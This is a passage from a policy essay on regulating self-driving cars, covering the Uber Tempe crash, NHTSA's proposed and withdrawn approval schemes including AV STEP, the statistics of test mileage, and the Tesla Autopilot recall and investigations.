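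The NTSB's timeline differs in several ways. The whole episode lasted 5.6 seconds. The longer figure may come from the investigators' early findings, since Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarizes them, puts the first detection "about 6 seconds before impact". The sensors' classifications of Herzberg never settled on "pedestrian", and there was little direct conflict between the sensors. Radar produced the first classification and lidar all the later ones, so the disagreement was mostly between successive classifications.

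Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept predicting that the object would stay out of the car's path, so the car drove on. It was not delaying a decision to gain accuracy. Extra time did not help, because the software discarded the object's tracking history whenever it changed the classification. Uber's design clearly traded reaction speed for accuracy only in the final 1.2 seconds, when it used one second to check for a false alarm instead of braking.

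Cooper and Levy's remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis. They suggest that a car should be able to detect its own uncertainty and respond to it, and that slowing down would probably have been safe on a road with no other traffic. A rule requiring the car to slow when its classification of an object near its path keeps changing would have addressed the failure, whichever sensor caused it.

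They are less convincing about the operator. They doubt that she could have intervened, because research on partly automated cars found that people take 17 seconds on average to regain full control. But Uber had told her to watch the road constantly, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Someone doing that would not need 17 seconds to brake. The figure is better evidence against designs that let people look away and then ask them to take over.

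### Why the choice is a public one

Uber's pause before braking supports the claim that such choices involve public values. Needless emergency braking mainly endangers the people in the car and in the car behind, while missed braking endangers whoever is in front. Uber had some reason to worry about the car behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of them. The NTSB did not say that needless braking caused these crashes. Even so, the pause moved some risk from people in cars to people on foot, who had no part in the decision.

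A driving system has too many settings for public officials to debate them all. Cooper and colleagues argue that officials should focus on the trade-off between accuracy and speed, because they can understand it without reading code. Examining that trade-off would have brought the pause to a regulator's attention. It might not have revealed that the software discarded past positions, which was probably the more important flaw, so officials would need to ask about other design choices too.

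To show that regulators can take a different approach, Cooper and Levy contrast NHTSA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA requires drug companies to run several phases of clinical trials before it will approve a new drug, and it accepts the delay in order to know more. NHTSA, which relies on self-certification and recalls, must gather much of the evidence itself after something goes wrong. The two agencies balance accuracy and speed differently. Cooper and colleagues write that NHTSA favours restraint so that companies can develop and deploy new technology quickly, and that the public loses correctness and transparency as a result. They add in a footnote that the gain in speed is contestable. Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), still recommends such trade-offs as a way to explain the risks of machine learning to policymakers.

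The FDA is a good model for making companies prove that a product is safe before they sell it, but a weaker one for inspecting technical design. It mainly judges how patients fare in trials, and it can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. An approved drug also stays the same, while a robotaxi's software may change many times a year. Following the FDA model literally would mean something like a large driving trial before release, paid for by the company.

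Cooper and Levy also fear that manufacturers will use complexity to hide misconduct. They cite the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and an ignition-switch defect that General Motors concealed for ten years while at least 124 people died. Uber's case looks different because the company gave the NTSB its data, and nothing suggests that it had hidden the braking pause from officials, who had not been in a position to ask about it. A legal duty to answer an agency's questions before testing might therefore have achieved a good deal without new technical tools, at least with a developer willing to answer honestly.

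### What a reviewer could have found

The pause was a deliberate rule with a fixed length, a numerical threshold and a stated purpose. A reviewer who asked what the car did when a collision was imminent would probably have learned of it. A voluntary self-assessment might not have mentioned it, because NHTSA asked only for summary information on 12 broad topics, and the NTSB found that the published self-assessments varied considerably in detail.

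It is harder to say whether the reviewer would have objected. The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are common. It criticized Uber for removing one safeguard after another. The car would not brake merely to soften a crash, Volvo's system was off, and there was no second person in the car. A reviewer would have had to consider these facts together to see that a pedestrian's only protection during that second was one operator, whom the car did not alert and whom supervisors seldom checked. An experienced engineer could have seen that danger without reading any code. But it is easy to overestimate what a reviewer would have noticed, because everyone now knows what to look for.

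The rule about past positions would have been easier to miss. It sounds harmless unless one imagines an object that the software keeps reclassifying, and a written description of the system might not bring that case to mind. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, like the one Thatcham ran on the standard Volvo, would probably have exposed the problem at once, even if nobody present understood the cause. But few people would have thought of that test in advance. An examiner who knew how the software handled reclassified objects would have had a reason to test it with something hard to classify. In the Tempe case, examining the design would have been most valuable for choosing better performance tests.

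### Reading the record after a crash

Cooper and Levy want the same tools for investigating crashes. Without them, they argue, a manufacturer could blame a careless bug on the unavoidable limits of making decisions quickly. Logging also involves the trade-off, because it uses computing power that the car needs for driving. Cooper and Levy therefore want standards, set in advance, for what a car must record. NHTSA's 2016 policy had asked for all information relevant to a crash but did not specify how much that is.

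Investigators had detailed records of the Tempe crash, so it does not show a need for better ones. Uber's data let them time each change of classification to within a tenth of a second, and they checked the car's movements against data from Volvo's own equipment. Cooper and colleagues concede that assigning responsibility for the crash did not require a more detailed explanation, since several seconds is a very long time for a computer. They expect the tools to matter in closer cases, where a fraction of a second separates a bug from a defensible choice.

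The crash does support Cooper and Levy's concern about cost. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so a family that sued would need its own experts to explain the software to a jury. Cooper and Levy argue that tools that explain the trade-off in plain terms would reduce the need for such experts. Lowering the cost of proof would also make liability a stronger deterrent.

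### When no engineer wrote the rule

The NTSB could describe Uber's rules for prediction and braking in plain language because engineers had written them. Investigators could also list every change in the system's classification, but they could not say why it labeled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. Driving systems generally use machine learning for classification.

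Since then, several developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, have moved to "end-to-end" models, in which a neural network trained on large amounts of driving turns sensor data more or less directly into a path for the car. Such a network may contain no rule about discarding an object's earlier positions or waiting a second before braking, but it could still behave as though it had one. A reviewer who inspected the network would find only a very large set of numbers.

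Cooper and Levy mention the worry that nobody can explain a learned system's mistakes, but they concentrate on the trade-off. Their tools would measure how much a car's sensors disagree, and for how long. An end-to-end model may never produce a separate judgement from each sensor, so there may be no disagreement to measure. A regulator could ask developers to train the model to report the objects it detects along with its chosen path, but that report might not reflect what determined the path.

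Reviewers could still examine much of the design. A larger network tends to be more accurate but takes longer to process each moment, so developers still have to trade accuracy against speed when they choose the network's size and how many times a second it runs. A reviewer could also ask which sensors the car uses, what driving the developer trained the network on, and whether any conventional code can override it. If Uber had added its braking pause to an end-to-end system as an override, a reviewer could have found it just as easily.

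But if Uber had instead trained the network with a penalty for needless braking, a reviewer could have seen from the penalty that the company cared about false alarms. The only way to find out how long the car would hesitate in front of a person with a bicycle would have been to test it, in simulation or on a track. Reviewing technical design is therefore likely to reveal less about these models than it would have about Uber's 2018 software, so regulators have to rely more on performance tests.

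### Whether standards would slow developers down

Opponents of approval before sale have long argued successfully that it would hold back innovation in cars. Cooper and Levy reply that standards can encourage innovation, especially in safety. They credit manufacturers' legal duty of care to make safe vehicles with encouraging seat belts, airbags and crashworthy glass. But courts enforce that duty through lawsuits, so the example is better evidence for liability than for standards or approval.

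Uber's response to the crash is better evidence. Before the crash, Uber and Volvo had both regarded their systems as incompatible. Afterwards, Uber's engineers moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. They also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. All these changes were in place when road tests resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That result is to be expected, since the engineers had studied the crash, but they were evidently able to make the changes. A rule requiring test cars to keep working emergency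 braking could have forced Uber to make some of them before the crash.

Such a rule would have had a drawback. Uber stopped all road testing for those nine months, then resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It reported that false alarms had not increased without the pause before braking, but it had shown this only at speeds up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 44 mph.

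## The federal approval process proposed in 2016 and never adopted

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA asked the public whether it should have the power to approve self-driving vehicles before companies could sell them. It published the policy in September, eighteen months before the Tempe crash and the same month Uber began picking up passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh. The agency took no position on the question. Over the next decade it considered several milder forms of early review, and in June 2026 it withdrew the most developed of them.

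### Approval in full or in part

Under the fullest version of the proposal, Congress would ban the sale of any vehicle at Levels 3 to 5 until NHTSA had assessed its safety and approved it. The usual tests would apply to whatever the existing standards covered. For everything else, which at first would include nearly all of the driving, NHTSA's staff would have to rely on engineering judgement. The agency conceded that companies would struggle to predict its decisions, and that the change would require a new statute and a large increase in its resources. It also suggested that federal approval might make the public more willing to accept these vehicles, and so speed up their introduction.

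NHTSA also described two hybrids. In the first, manufacturers would still certify that their vehicles met existing standards, and NHTSA, or outside experts it supervised, would approve only the automated features that no standard covered. Once NHTSA knew enough to write an objective test for a feature, it would issue a standard and the feature would move to self-certification. The second would require approval for the most safety-critical systems and self-certification for simpler automation.

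The agency's own department already had an approval process for hazardous materials. The office that regulates them lets shippers certify much of what they send, but it requires an independent body's approval for some of the riskiest activities, and explosives also need the office's own approval. The applicant bears the burden of proof. The office can attach conditions or an expiry date to an approval and can suspend it later.

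A weaker power, which NHTSA called "safety assurance", would require companies to submit test results and risk analyses before deployment, but they would not have to wait for permission. NHTSA thought it could do much of this under existing law, whereas any form of approval needed legislation from Congress. That helps explain why its later efforts focused on information.

### The comparison with aircraft

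NHTSA studied the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) most closely because the FAA already approves complicated products that depend on software, such as autopilots. A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into commercial service until the FAA certifies the design. The process runs from the first concept to checks after certification and usually takes three to five years. The Boeing 787 took eight years and an estimated 200,000 hours of FAA staff time. NHTSA attributed the delay partly to the aircraft's advanced design and partly to the distance between factories, with wings made in Japan and fuselages in the United States.

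The FAA's method is closer to a review of technical design than anything NHTSA does. The manufacturer has to identify the functions that safety depends on, work out how each could fail and how serious the failure would be, and set requirements and tests that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The aim is to make changes before the design is final.

FAA officials warned NHTSA that the two industries differ. The FAA deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers release new models every year. For small drones, which come in many designs, the FAA chose in 2016 to allow flights without certifying each design as airworthy. Robotaxis fall in between. Few companies develop them, and they do not have to follow the model-year cycle, but their software changes far more often than an airliner does.

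### From four months' notice to a voluntary summary

The 2016 policy also asked developers for a 15-point safety assessment at least four months before they tested a new automated feature on public roads. The assessment was voluntary, but Miller, Beales and Pérez (2016), in *Public Interest Comment on The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Policy Guidance*, objected that it would probably delay testing by about four months. They also asked what NHTSA would do with the information when it had no standard to compare it with. The question was fair, and in 2020 the agency gave much the same reason, the lack of a standard, for declining to evaluate such assessments.

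The 2017 guidance that replaced the policy dropped the four months' notice and the discussion of approval, leaving only the voluntary self-assessments.

Three years later, NHTSA (2020) asked for comments on a "safety framework" for automated driving. It proposed to focus on four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response, and carrying out the plan. Uber's system had failed at recognition and planning. NHTSA thought binding standards might be premature, because a standard written too early could measure the wrong thing, hold back better designs and falsely reassure the public. The agency also asked how it could write a rule when there was no commercial product to test it on, the same problem that had led it to lose several airbag and brake cases in the 1970s.

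Some respondents wanted NHTSA to wait, but the Center for Auto Safety, Waymo and New York City encouraged it to collect and review safety cases. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use them.

### AV STEP

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme built around the safety case. The *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, would have been open to manufacturers, developers and fleet operators. Companies could have kept vehicles that met the federal standards on the road without joining, and could have used the programme to apply for exemptions for vehicles that did not.

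Step 1 of the programme covered vehicles with trained staff ready to take over, and Step 2 covered vehicles that had to operate without them. An applicant would first pay an independent assessor to examine how its work compared with industry standards, whether its safety case was sound, and whether its managers took safety seriously. The assessor would check, for example, whether the company had identified the situations in which a crash was likely, whether its simulation tools were accurate, and whether staff could report a problem without being punished. NHTSA would then question the applicant, propose conditions and issue a decision.

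NHTSA said admission "would not be an assurance of safety". It would mean only that the company had shown sound engineering processes and adequate resources. The agency did not think any existing test could settle whether an automated driving system was safe, so it proposed to judge how carefully the company had reached its own conclusion. The technical design would serve as evidence for that judgment. An assessor could have reported that the safety case ignored objects the software kept reclassifying, but NHTSA would not have had to approve the way the software tracked them.

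NHTSA also wanted the programme to give the public more information. It planned to publish where each participant operated, how many vehicles it ran, the conditions they were designed for, the industry standards they fully met, and how often a vehicle had to be recovered from the road. It did not plan to publish the safety case. A cyclist in Phoenix could have found out that robotaxis were operating nearby at up to 45 mph, but not how they predict whether a cyclist is about to turn. The agency would have seen much more, but only for companies that chose to apply.

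If a problem arose later, NHTSA could have changed a participant's conditions within ten business days, or immediately if the problem was severe. This would have been faster than a defect investigation, and the agency would not have needed to show an unreasonable risk first.

### Why NHTSA withdrew it

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing its own re-evaluation, the public comments and its progress on other initiatives. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving but concluded from the industry's comments that few companies would join. Commenters also disagreed about how the programme should fit with state rules, and several had doubts about the independent assessors.

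The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most of the car industry, told NHTSA that for most applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefit. It wanted companies to certify their own safety cases, as they certify their own vehicles, and it wanted participants to be free of conflicting state rules. It also asked NHTSA to keep the type, number and position of a vehicle's sensors confidential before launch, and not to ask for their make and model. Sensors are among the easiest design choices for an outsider to understand, so confidentiality would have kept even the basics of the design from the public until the vehicle was on the road.

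For large developers, the main obstacle to joining AV STEP was probably the lack of benefit rather than the cost. NHTSA expected an application to cost about $507,000 on average, most of it for the assessor, and participation to cost about $212,000 a year. A company whose cars met the standards would pay this, accept new conditions and gain little except a better reputation. AV STEP's exemptions might have attracted companies whose cars did not meet the standards. But NHTSA expanded a separate exemption programme in April 2025 and, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), is now preparing guidance to speed up another kind of exemption, so these companies also have less need of AV STEP.

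A voluntary scheme also tends to attract careful developers, who can pass the review and may like the publicity, while those with weak safety cases have every reason to stay away. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, asked NHTSA to make the programme compulsory for this technology, so industry's lack of interest is poor evidence against a mandatory version. In 2016 NHTSA itself planned a rule to make the safety assessment compulsory. It could probably still require companies to submit safety cases under existing law, but it would need authority from Congress to keep a vehicle off the road until it was satisfied.

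### How many lives delay might cost

The oldest objection to approval is that the delay would kill people. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a longer federal review means more deaths in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

*Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (Thierer and Watney, 2016) estimated how many more people would die if an approval process slowed the spread of self-driving cars. It was written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which generally favours light regulation. The estimates assumed that self-driving cars would otherwise spread along an S-shaped curve over 30 years, starting in 2017. Under that assumption, a 5 percent slowdown led to 15,500 extra deaths, a 10 percent slowdown to 34,600, and a 25 percent slowdown, which stretched the rollout to 40 years, to 112,400.

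Miller and colleagues at George Washington University considered a narrower case, in which automated technology cut deaths in new vehicles by just 1 percent. They estimated that a delay of three to five years, based on the FAA's record, would lead to between 850 and 1,297 additional deaths.

Neither comment estimated how much delay approval would cause. Thierer and Watney acknowledged this and offered a range. More importantly, they assumed that automated cars would be twice as safe as human drivers from the first day and ten times as safe by the end, which left no defects for a reviewer to find. To support the first figure, they cited 222 million miles driven in Tesla cars using Autopilot, with one death in the United States. They admitted that the sample was small, but it was also the wrong kind of evidence, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and a human was supposed to be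 watching the road. Even taken at face value, one death in 222 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2.1 per 100 million, nearly double the human average they used.

Miller and colleagues also argued that early review would achieve little because new technology reaches few cars at first, so a fault would harm few people before someone fixed it. Ford introduced an early anti-skid brake in 1969, and by the 1990 model year only 7.6 percent of cars had anti-lock brakes. Miller and colleagues calculated that even the best-selling car of 2015 would have only about six driver deaths in its first year at normal rates, a figure that excludes passengers and people outside the car.

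This argument weakens their own estimate of the harm from delay. If few cars have the technology at first, a one-year delay initially causes few additional deaths. Cutting deaths across a whole model year by 1 percent would require roughly one new car in fifty to drive itself and be twice as safe as the rest. That is more than 300,000 cars, far more than any robotaxi company operates a decade later.

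In the early years, the risks of delaying and deploying automated vehicles are roughly balanced. Suppose a fleet would drive 500 million miles next year, a distance over which ordinary drivers would be involved in about 5.5 deaths. A year's delay would lead to about 2.7 additional deaths if the fleet is half as deadly as ordinary drivers, and would prevent about 5.5 if it is twice as deadly. The very large totals in the Mercatus model come from later decades and assume that the industry never makes up the lost time.

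After 2016, automated cars with ordinary controls still needed no federal approval, yet NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that most automated vehicles were in testing and that the public could buy very few. This also suggests that something other than approval held the technology back.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, made a more careful version of the case. It compared two policies under many assumptions about the future. One allowed self-driving cars onto the market once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over 30 years the permissive policy saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but not against requiring approval, since an agency could adopt the 10 percent threshold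 itself. However, nobody could tell in advance whether a car had reached that threshold.

### What test miles can prove

Deaths are rare per mile, so measuring how often a car causes them takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock showed this with a short calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Suppose a car's true death rate is *r* per mile. If deaths happen independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is very nearly

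*e^(−rn)*

A regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than human drivers. That means driving far enough that a car exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ r*

In 2013 the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The national rate has moved since, but this makes little difference. At NHTSA's estimate of 1.20 for 2024, the answer is 250 million miles, and at its estimate of 1.06 for the first half of 2025, it is 283 million. (A safer country makes the test harder.)

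The same formula shows what a shorter record can establish:

| Miles driven without a death | Highest death rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers at 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 60 | 55 times as high |
| 50 million | 6.0 | 5.5 times as high |
| 275 million | 1.09 | Equal |
| 550 million | 0.54 | Half |

Requiring a clean record would also be unfair to good cars. A car half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so the agency would usually reject it. Allowing one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Distinguishing a car that is 10 percent safer than a human driver from one that is equally safe, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, would take more than 50 billion miles. RAND's lower threshold may be the right one, but no developer could show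 before release that its car had met it.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer could show an acceptable injury rate with about 3.9 million injury-free miles, which a test programme could cover. But a car can avoid minor collisions well and still have a rare fault that kills someone, as Uber's did, so an agency couldn't simply infer the death rate from the injury rate. The national figures also include crashes involving drunk drivers and motorcycles, and crashes on rural roads at night, which makes them a lenient standard for a new car on city streets.

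Developers could not give an agency statistical proof of safety before release, because only a company that already runs a large commercial fleet can gather enough miles. This weakens the case for leaving developers alone just as much, since they lack that proof too. A developer's confidence rests on simulation, track tests, near misses and its engineers' understanding of the design. A reviewer would have to look at the same evidence, so technical design matters more to an early decision than it would if a road test could establish safety.

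### Approval in stages

In *Regulating Autonomous Systems* (2017), David Danks and Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University proposed managing this uncertainty with a staged process modeled on trials of new drugs, which involve more people at each phase. A self-driving system would go from simulation to closely supervised driving in a few places and then to wider use, with a regulator deciding at each stage whether the evidence justified the next.

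A first stage of 5 million miles would provide almost no evidence about the death rate, but it would limit the harm. Even a car ten times as deadly as a human driver would be expected to kill about 0.5 people over that distance, and it would probably have enough less serious crashes to show that it was dangerous. The regulator could learn from the same small early fleets that Miller and colleagues relied on, but someone outside the company would decide when the fleet could grow.

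Staging also reduces the harm from delay, since safer cars begin saving lives during the trial. But a developer's investors may not wait for a slow agency, and it is unclear whether 50 million miles with a good safety record would be enough. AV STEP would have been a mild form of staging, with separate steps for vehicles with and without trained staff. A company would have needed a new application to move from one step to the next.

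Thierer and Watney might answer that this is still a prior restraint on experiment, and that regulators can see and correct the harm from a bad product they allow but never see the benefits of a good one they refuse. That asymmetry is real, but it depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to its cause. This usually happens after a fatal crash. It is less certain when a fault causes a few more minor collisions than a better design would have had, particularly when only the company holds the data.

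### Software that keeps changing

Frequent software updates make both testing and approval harder. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need more than a year on a single software version to reach 275 million miles.

In 2016, NHTSA raised the possibility of new rules for software that companies change after sale. Thierer and Watney replied that such rules could lead to endless official meddling in code, and that constant revision makes systems safer. Miller and colleagues asked NHTSA at least not to obstruct updates that fix safety or security problems. They were right about those updates, because it would be indefensible to keep a known fault on the road while an official reviewed the repair. Any approval scheme therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes.

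Under an approval process, most updates need not go back to the agency. The conditions of each company's admission to AV STEP would have determined which changes it had to report. The company would have had to give NHTSA only seven days' notice of a reportable change if an independent assessor judged that it would not materially affect the original assessment. Otherwise, the company would have had to wait for written approval. A company might have been able to improve a car's response to traffic cones with notice alone, but it would probably have needed approval to remove a sensor.

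The weak point is deciding which changes are material. Retraining an end-to-end network to handle traffic cones may also change how the car responds to cyclists. A reviewer would have to rely on the developer to rerun a large set of tests after each update and report anything that got worse. NHTSA assumed that each participant would file about one change report per year, which looks low for software of this kind.

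### Who would do the reviewing

NHTSA knew in 2016 that it lacked the staff for an approval process. Its *Fact Sheet* on the policy listed a network of outside experts and special hiring powers, including more flexible pay, among the resources it might need. The agency has since lost more than a quarter of its workforce in the federal staff reductions of 2025. Companies can wait a long time for an answer when an agency has too few people to review applications, and the Alliance doubted that NHTSA could even process the data that AV STEP would have produced.

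AV STEP, however, required only modest staffing. NHTSA estimated that reviewing an application would take 953 hours, about half a year's work for one person, and that overseeing a participant would take 329 hours a year. With five applications a year and an average of 17 participants, the programme would take 10,293 hours a year, the work of about five full-time employees. Certifying the Boeing 787 alone took almost twenty times as many hours. NHTSA would find it hard to hire five good engineers at government salaries, but the programme would need far fewer staff than the comparison with aviation suggests.

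The figure is low because an independent assessor would have done most of the work. NHTSA expected a full independent assessment to cost $800,000, nearly eight times what it would spend on its own review. The applicant would choose and pay the assessor. To protect the assessor's independence, NHTSA proposed to disqualify anyone with a financial stake in the applicant or a fee that depended on the result. Companies would also have to disclose any other assessments they had begun, so that they could not quietly drop an unfavourable one and try again.

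Aviation shows why such safeguards matter. Since 1958 the law has let the FAA delegate some of its checks to experts employed by aircraft manufacturers, which has helped keep most certifications to three to five years. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. On each flight, software that Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and investigators later found that key FAA staff did not fully understand it.

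The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX despite having far more engineers and experience than NHTSA, as opponents of approval can fairly point out. But the aircraft's dangerous feature was a critical function that relied on one sensor, and a reviewer can recognise that kind of design choice without reading code. The FAA missed its significance largely because it had left so much of the assessment to Boeing. NHTSA, with fewer specialists, would be under even more pressure to rely on what developers and their assessors told it. Congress responded to the FAA's failure in December 2020 by giving the agency closer control over manufacturers' experts, and it kept the approval requirement.

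## Tesla Autopilot: recall and jury trial after fatal crashes

When a vehicle on American roads turns out to be dangerous, NHTSA can press for a recall and injured people can sue. Tesla's Autopilot has been through both a recall and a jury trial over much the same fault. Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the car ahead with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. It is a driver-assistance system (Level 2), so a person has to supervise it. The main question for both NHTSA and the jury was therefore whether Tesla had done enough to keep that person watching the road, rather than whether the software could drive safely alone.

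### From the first death to the recall

In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car drove into the side of a lorry with Autopilot engaged. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB also investigated the crash, and in 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla's cars measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor guide to attention. Tesla did not respond to the recommendations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a later crash.

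From January 2018, Teslas on Autopilot also ran into police cars, fire engines and other vehicles that had stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven such collisions. In June 2022 it moved to a more thorough stage, an engineering analysis, and published its first findings in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

The list had grown to sixteen collisions, all on the kind of highway for which Tesla intended Autopilot. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all. The drivers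 had apparently satisfied Tesla's attention check without watching the road.

Tesla could argue that these drivers had misused the system. NHTSA answered that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Courts had accepted the same principle in the 1970s in cases where owners had overloaded their cars.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. By then it covered 2,031,220 cars, up from an estimated 830,000 in 2022. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

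| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing so much of the driving, but its checks on the driver were too weak. It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The investigators did not compare crashes with miles driven, so their figures don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. They didn't need to show this, since the legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and a system can have a dangerous flaw even if it prevents other crashes.

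NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in the last quarter of 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of every car it had built with Autopilot, conceding that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver, including when the car was off the highway or approaching a traffic light. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer for a time. But Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for.

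| Event | Date | Time until the recall |
|---|---|---|
| First fatal Autopilot crash that federal agencies investigated | May 2016 | 7 years 7 months |
| NTSB recommends limits on use and better checks on drivers | September 2017 | 6 years 3 months |
| First collision on NHTSA's list | January 2018 | 5 years 11 months |
| NHTSA opens its investigation | August 2021 | 2 years 4 months |
| NHTSA and Tesla discuss the findings | October to December 2023 | Under 3 months |

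Tesla agreed to a remedy within weeks of those discussions, so writing the software did not cause the long delay. Most of the delay came before NHTSA began investigating the pattern in August 2021. The investigation then took 28 months, compared with the usual 4 to 18.

### Doubts about the remedy

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, along with worrying results from the agency's own early tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems but were not part of the recall. A company that fixes a safety defect through an ordinary update avoids recall duties such as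 notifying owners and reporting to the agency, so outsiders may never learn of the defect.

More than two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was still asking whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Because people choose which videos to post, the count can't show how common this is, but it suggests some drivers can still defeat the checks.

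NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires an attentive driver. An investigation opened in October 2024 concerns whether the software detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its vision, and whether it warns the driver. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. A second investigation, opened in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, covers 2.9 million cars, many of them also included in the first. The Autopilot case took 18 months to go from engineering analysis to recall, and at that pace a recall over visibility would come in about September 2027.

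Tesla's leaders cite company statistics that they say prove Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found in 2026 that Tesla had compared crashes serious enough to set off the airbags in its cars with a national rate that includes much milder crashes, and had compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. Two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026).

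### Can reports and recalls be enough?

The law professor Matthew Wansley argues in *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (2024) that this kind of ex post control could become effective regulation. Conventional standards can only test a vehicle in a controlled setting, he says, but automated vehicles must also handle rare situations that nobody thought to include in a test. Regulators therefore have to monitor how a system performs on real roads. He sees NHTSA moving in this direction by ordering developers to report crashes promptly and pushing them to recall faulty software quickly. Developers who expect close monitoring and a credible threat of recall have a reason to put safety first.

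Wansley recommends three changes. Every new vehicle should be able to send safety data and receive updates wirelessly. Crash reporting should be universal. And when a system creates an unreasonable risk, NHTSA should use a recall to restrict where it operates until the developer has written safer code.

The Autopilot investigation supports his argument about reporting. NHTSA learned of only 12 of the crashes it counted through owners' complaints, whereas 421 appeared in press reports or in the reports that a 2021 federal order requires from companies. (Some crashes appeared in more than one source.) Investigators learned of a 2020 collision with a police vehicle in El Paso through a company report in March 2022. The number of crashes that NHTSA set aside partly for lack of data is also a reason to collect better data from every car.

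Wansley's strategy looks weaker on speed. The years before 2021 should not count against it, because the reporting order did not yet exist. But even with the reports coming in, NHTSA took more than two years to obtain a recall, and has since spent longer than that deciding whether the remedy was adequate. The threat of a recall probably does little to discipline a company that can expect to keep selling the product for years while the agency investigates. Tesla also bore little of the usual cost of a recall, because it could update two million cars without bringing them into a garage.

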